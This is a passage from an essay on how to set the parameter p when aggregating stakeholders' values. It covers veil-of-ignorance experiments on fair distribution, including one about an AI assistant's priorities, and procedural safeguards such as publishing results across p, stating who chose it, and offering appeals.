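Abia Alonso and colleagues compare deliberation with aggregation by formula. They think deliberation can help people agree on what they mean by a value, and that it encourages voluntary compromise, whereas a formula may impose a result. But participants have to be recruited, discussion takes several rounds, and it can give different results when repeated with the same people. People may follow the group against their own judgement or push each other towards more extreme positions. The Delphi method reduces some of this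 social pressure by collecting anonymous answers over several rounds and showing participants a summary between rounds.

Random selection is a particular problem for choosing p, because the panel may decide how much protection a minority gets without hearing from it. If 1% of residents hold a minority opinion, a random panel of 45 has a 64% chance of including none of them. The organisers could reserve seats for minorities, but someone would have to decide which minorities get them. If the panel cannot agree, it will need to vote.

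A panel does not end the regress, but it could still be better than an open vote. Its members have time to consider cases in which they would lose, and they can agree on a compromise, such as a guaranteed maximum distance, that a ballot with only p = 1 and p = infinity would exclude.

### What people choose behind a veil of ignorance

Whoever sets the parameter is less able to favour themselves if they do not know which setting would help them. Researchers have tested what people prefer under such conditions, which imitate Rawls's original position.

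Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey published the best-known experiments in 1987. Groups of five students learned four principles for distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average above a guaranteed minimum, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between the richest and the poorest. The students discussed the principles and had to agree unanimously on one. The chosen principle determined the distribution of incomes, and a random draw gave each student a place in it, which set their pay.

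In *Choosing Justice* (1992), Frohlich and Oppenheimer reported that about 78% of 81 groups chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. About 12% chose the highest average alone, 9% chose the limited gap, and only one group chose to maximise the lowest income. Grzegorz Lissowski and colleagues repeated the experiment in Poland and found the same favourite in 1991.

Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to artificial intelligence in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. They ran five studies with 2,508 participants in total. In their game, players harvested trees from fields with different numbers of trees, and an AI assistant could help. Participants chose whether the assistant should raise the group's total harvest, which meant concentrating on the richer fields, or help the worst-off player. Only some of them knew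 which field they would have.

Participants who did not know their position were more likely to choose to help the worst-off. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice and were more likely to stand by it after learning their position. Attitudes to risk and political views did not adequately explain the difference.

The two findings are compatible, because Weidinger and colleagues did not offer a guaranteed minimum as an option. Someone who wanted to protect the worst-off player only up to a point had to choose between full priority and none. Very few of the groups that could choose a minimum wanted to maximise the lowest income.

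How researchers describe the veil also matters. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman (2019) asked people about dilemmas such as taking oxygen from one hospital patient to save nine others. Participants who first imagined having an equal chance of being each person involved were more willing to save the larger number. Equal chances are Harsanyi's version of the veil. Each person in these dilemmas had a life at stake, so the two sides differed only in size.

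These experiments all concerned money or tree yields, which researchers can assign by lot, rather than distances between opinions. Hiding people's own opinions from them is much harder. A vegan voting on how a city should merge its residents' values about food can guess that she is in the minority, whatever the organisers conceal.

The stakeholders could come closer to deciding behind a veil of ignorance by choosing p before they know which issues will come up, although this would work less well for someone who expects to be in the minority on nearly everything. The results from Frohlich and colleagues suggest that organisers who try this should offer a guaranteed maximum distance as well as the utilitarian and egalitarian extremes.

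### Safeguards for any choice of p

No candidate has a decisive claim to set p, and every voting rule for choosing p favours some settings over others. We can still set requirements for the process that do not depend on which setting is right.

Whoever runs the aggregation should publish the results for the whole range of p, so that readers can see which conclusions depend on the choice. The Dutch ranking of values was the same at every tested setting from 2 to 10, so disagreements about p within that range would not affect it. The score for the European norm permitting adoption changes sign as p varies, so whoever sets p should justify the choice.

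The Green Book is a useful model for such a publication. Under its guidance, analysts calculate "switching values", meaning how far an assumption would have to change before the preferred option stopped being good value. For the five stakeholders, the switching value is about p = 3.2, where A overtakes B. Ben and Eva can learn more about what is at stake from this number than from a plot of zones.

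The publication should also state which person or body chose p, and when. A choice made before the opinions were collected is easier to trust than one made afterwards. The same applies to the weights and the list of stakeholders, which can change the result as much as p can. An official who replaces equal weights with population weights is making a political decision, even if p stays the same.

Whoever sets p should explain whether it represents a belief about errors in the answers, an estimate of how losses grow with distance, or a moral priority for people far from the consensus. Evidence could refute the belief or the estimate, but the priority needs a moral defence. If they only call p = 2 "balanced", stakeholders won't know what to challenge. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) sets a better example. It includes a summary of findings and recommendations, with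 separate technical annexes so that specialists can check the reasoning behind a single number, the discount rate.

Stakeholders also need a way to appeal. They might claim that the program misread their answers, that the organisers left out people affected by the decision, or that a gap between the consensus and their own values is much worse for them than for others. A reviewer could correct the input, run the program again and publish what changed.

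Such checks become more important as p rises. If Eva's 0.9 turned out to be a typing error for 0.7, the median would stay at 0.30, but the midpoint would fall from 0.55 to 0.45 and B would overtake A. At p = infinity, the organisers should verify the most extreme answers before publishing a result. Ben's grade does not affect the midpoint, so he would have to challenge the choice of p, and the appeal body needs the power to reconsider that as well.
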